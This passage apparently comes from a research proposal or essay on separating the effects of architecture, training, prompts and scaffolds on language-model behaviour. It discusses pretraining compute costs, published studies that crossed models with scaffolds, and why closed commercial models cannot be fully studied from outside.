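Every plan except the last starts from one pretrained network of each design, so a difference between the designs could be an accident of pretraining rather than an effect of architecture, however often the researchers repeat the later stages. Repeating the pretraining with small models would partly solve this. In *LinMix* (2026), pretraining a 1-billion-weight model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours for a transformer and 272 for a hybrid, so eleven runs of each design on each of the three mixes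 would take about 17,000 GPU-hours. Models that small won't reason very maturely, but they could show whether a difference in retrieval or in short chains is repeatable.

SmolLM3 would be useful for repeating the data and prompt comparisons on another model family. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* announcement reports 24 days of training on 384 chips, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. The model is less than half the size of Olmo 3 7B but trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so it took almost as many GPU-hours as Olmo's pretraining. Short runs from a late checkpoint would again need far less compute.

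### Has anyone crossed all four causes?

No published study seems to have varied architecture, training, prompt and scaffold together, though several have varied two of them together. *DCAS* (2026) tested coding models in several scaffolds and found that every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained with. One fell from 49.7% to 20.4%. The original models varied less between scaffolds, which suggests that fine-tuning created the dependence on scaffold. So no training mix in the 72-cell design should contain examples from just one of its scaffolds.

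*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested every combination of six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores overall, but changed DeepSeek's result on TruthfulQA by 47.5 points. An experiment that tested only a few combinations could easily have missed that change.

Results are also harder to interpret when not every model is tested with every scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to particular pairs. Most of the models had run in only one scaffold, so this split depended largely on the statistical assumptions. Among the models and scaffolds that overlapped enough, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

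### Why closed models can't settle it from outside

Outsiders can change the prompt they send to a commercial model and put their own scaffold around it, but they can't retrain the model on edited data, replace its attention layers or directly alter its internal features. The company may also add a hidden system prompt, or update the model without changing its name, which would spoil a comparison lasting several weeks.

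Comparing two models from one company doesn't isolate the cause either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's shift on Liu and Ren's benchmark was 0.38, about four times that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and Ren attribute the difference to post-training, partly because both models come from Google and probably share much of their training. They could well be right, but the models may also differ in size, design and data, and only Google knows by how much.

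Models with downloadable weights but secret training data allow only part of the design. Researchers can alter their features and train them further, but can't remove an example from the original data and retrain. Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could run the whole design on small versions of their own models, which would teach them more about their products than any outside test could.
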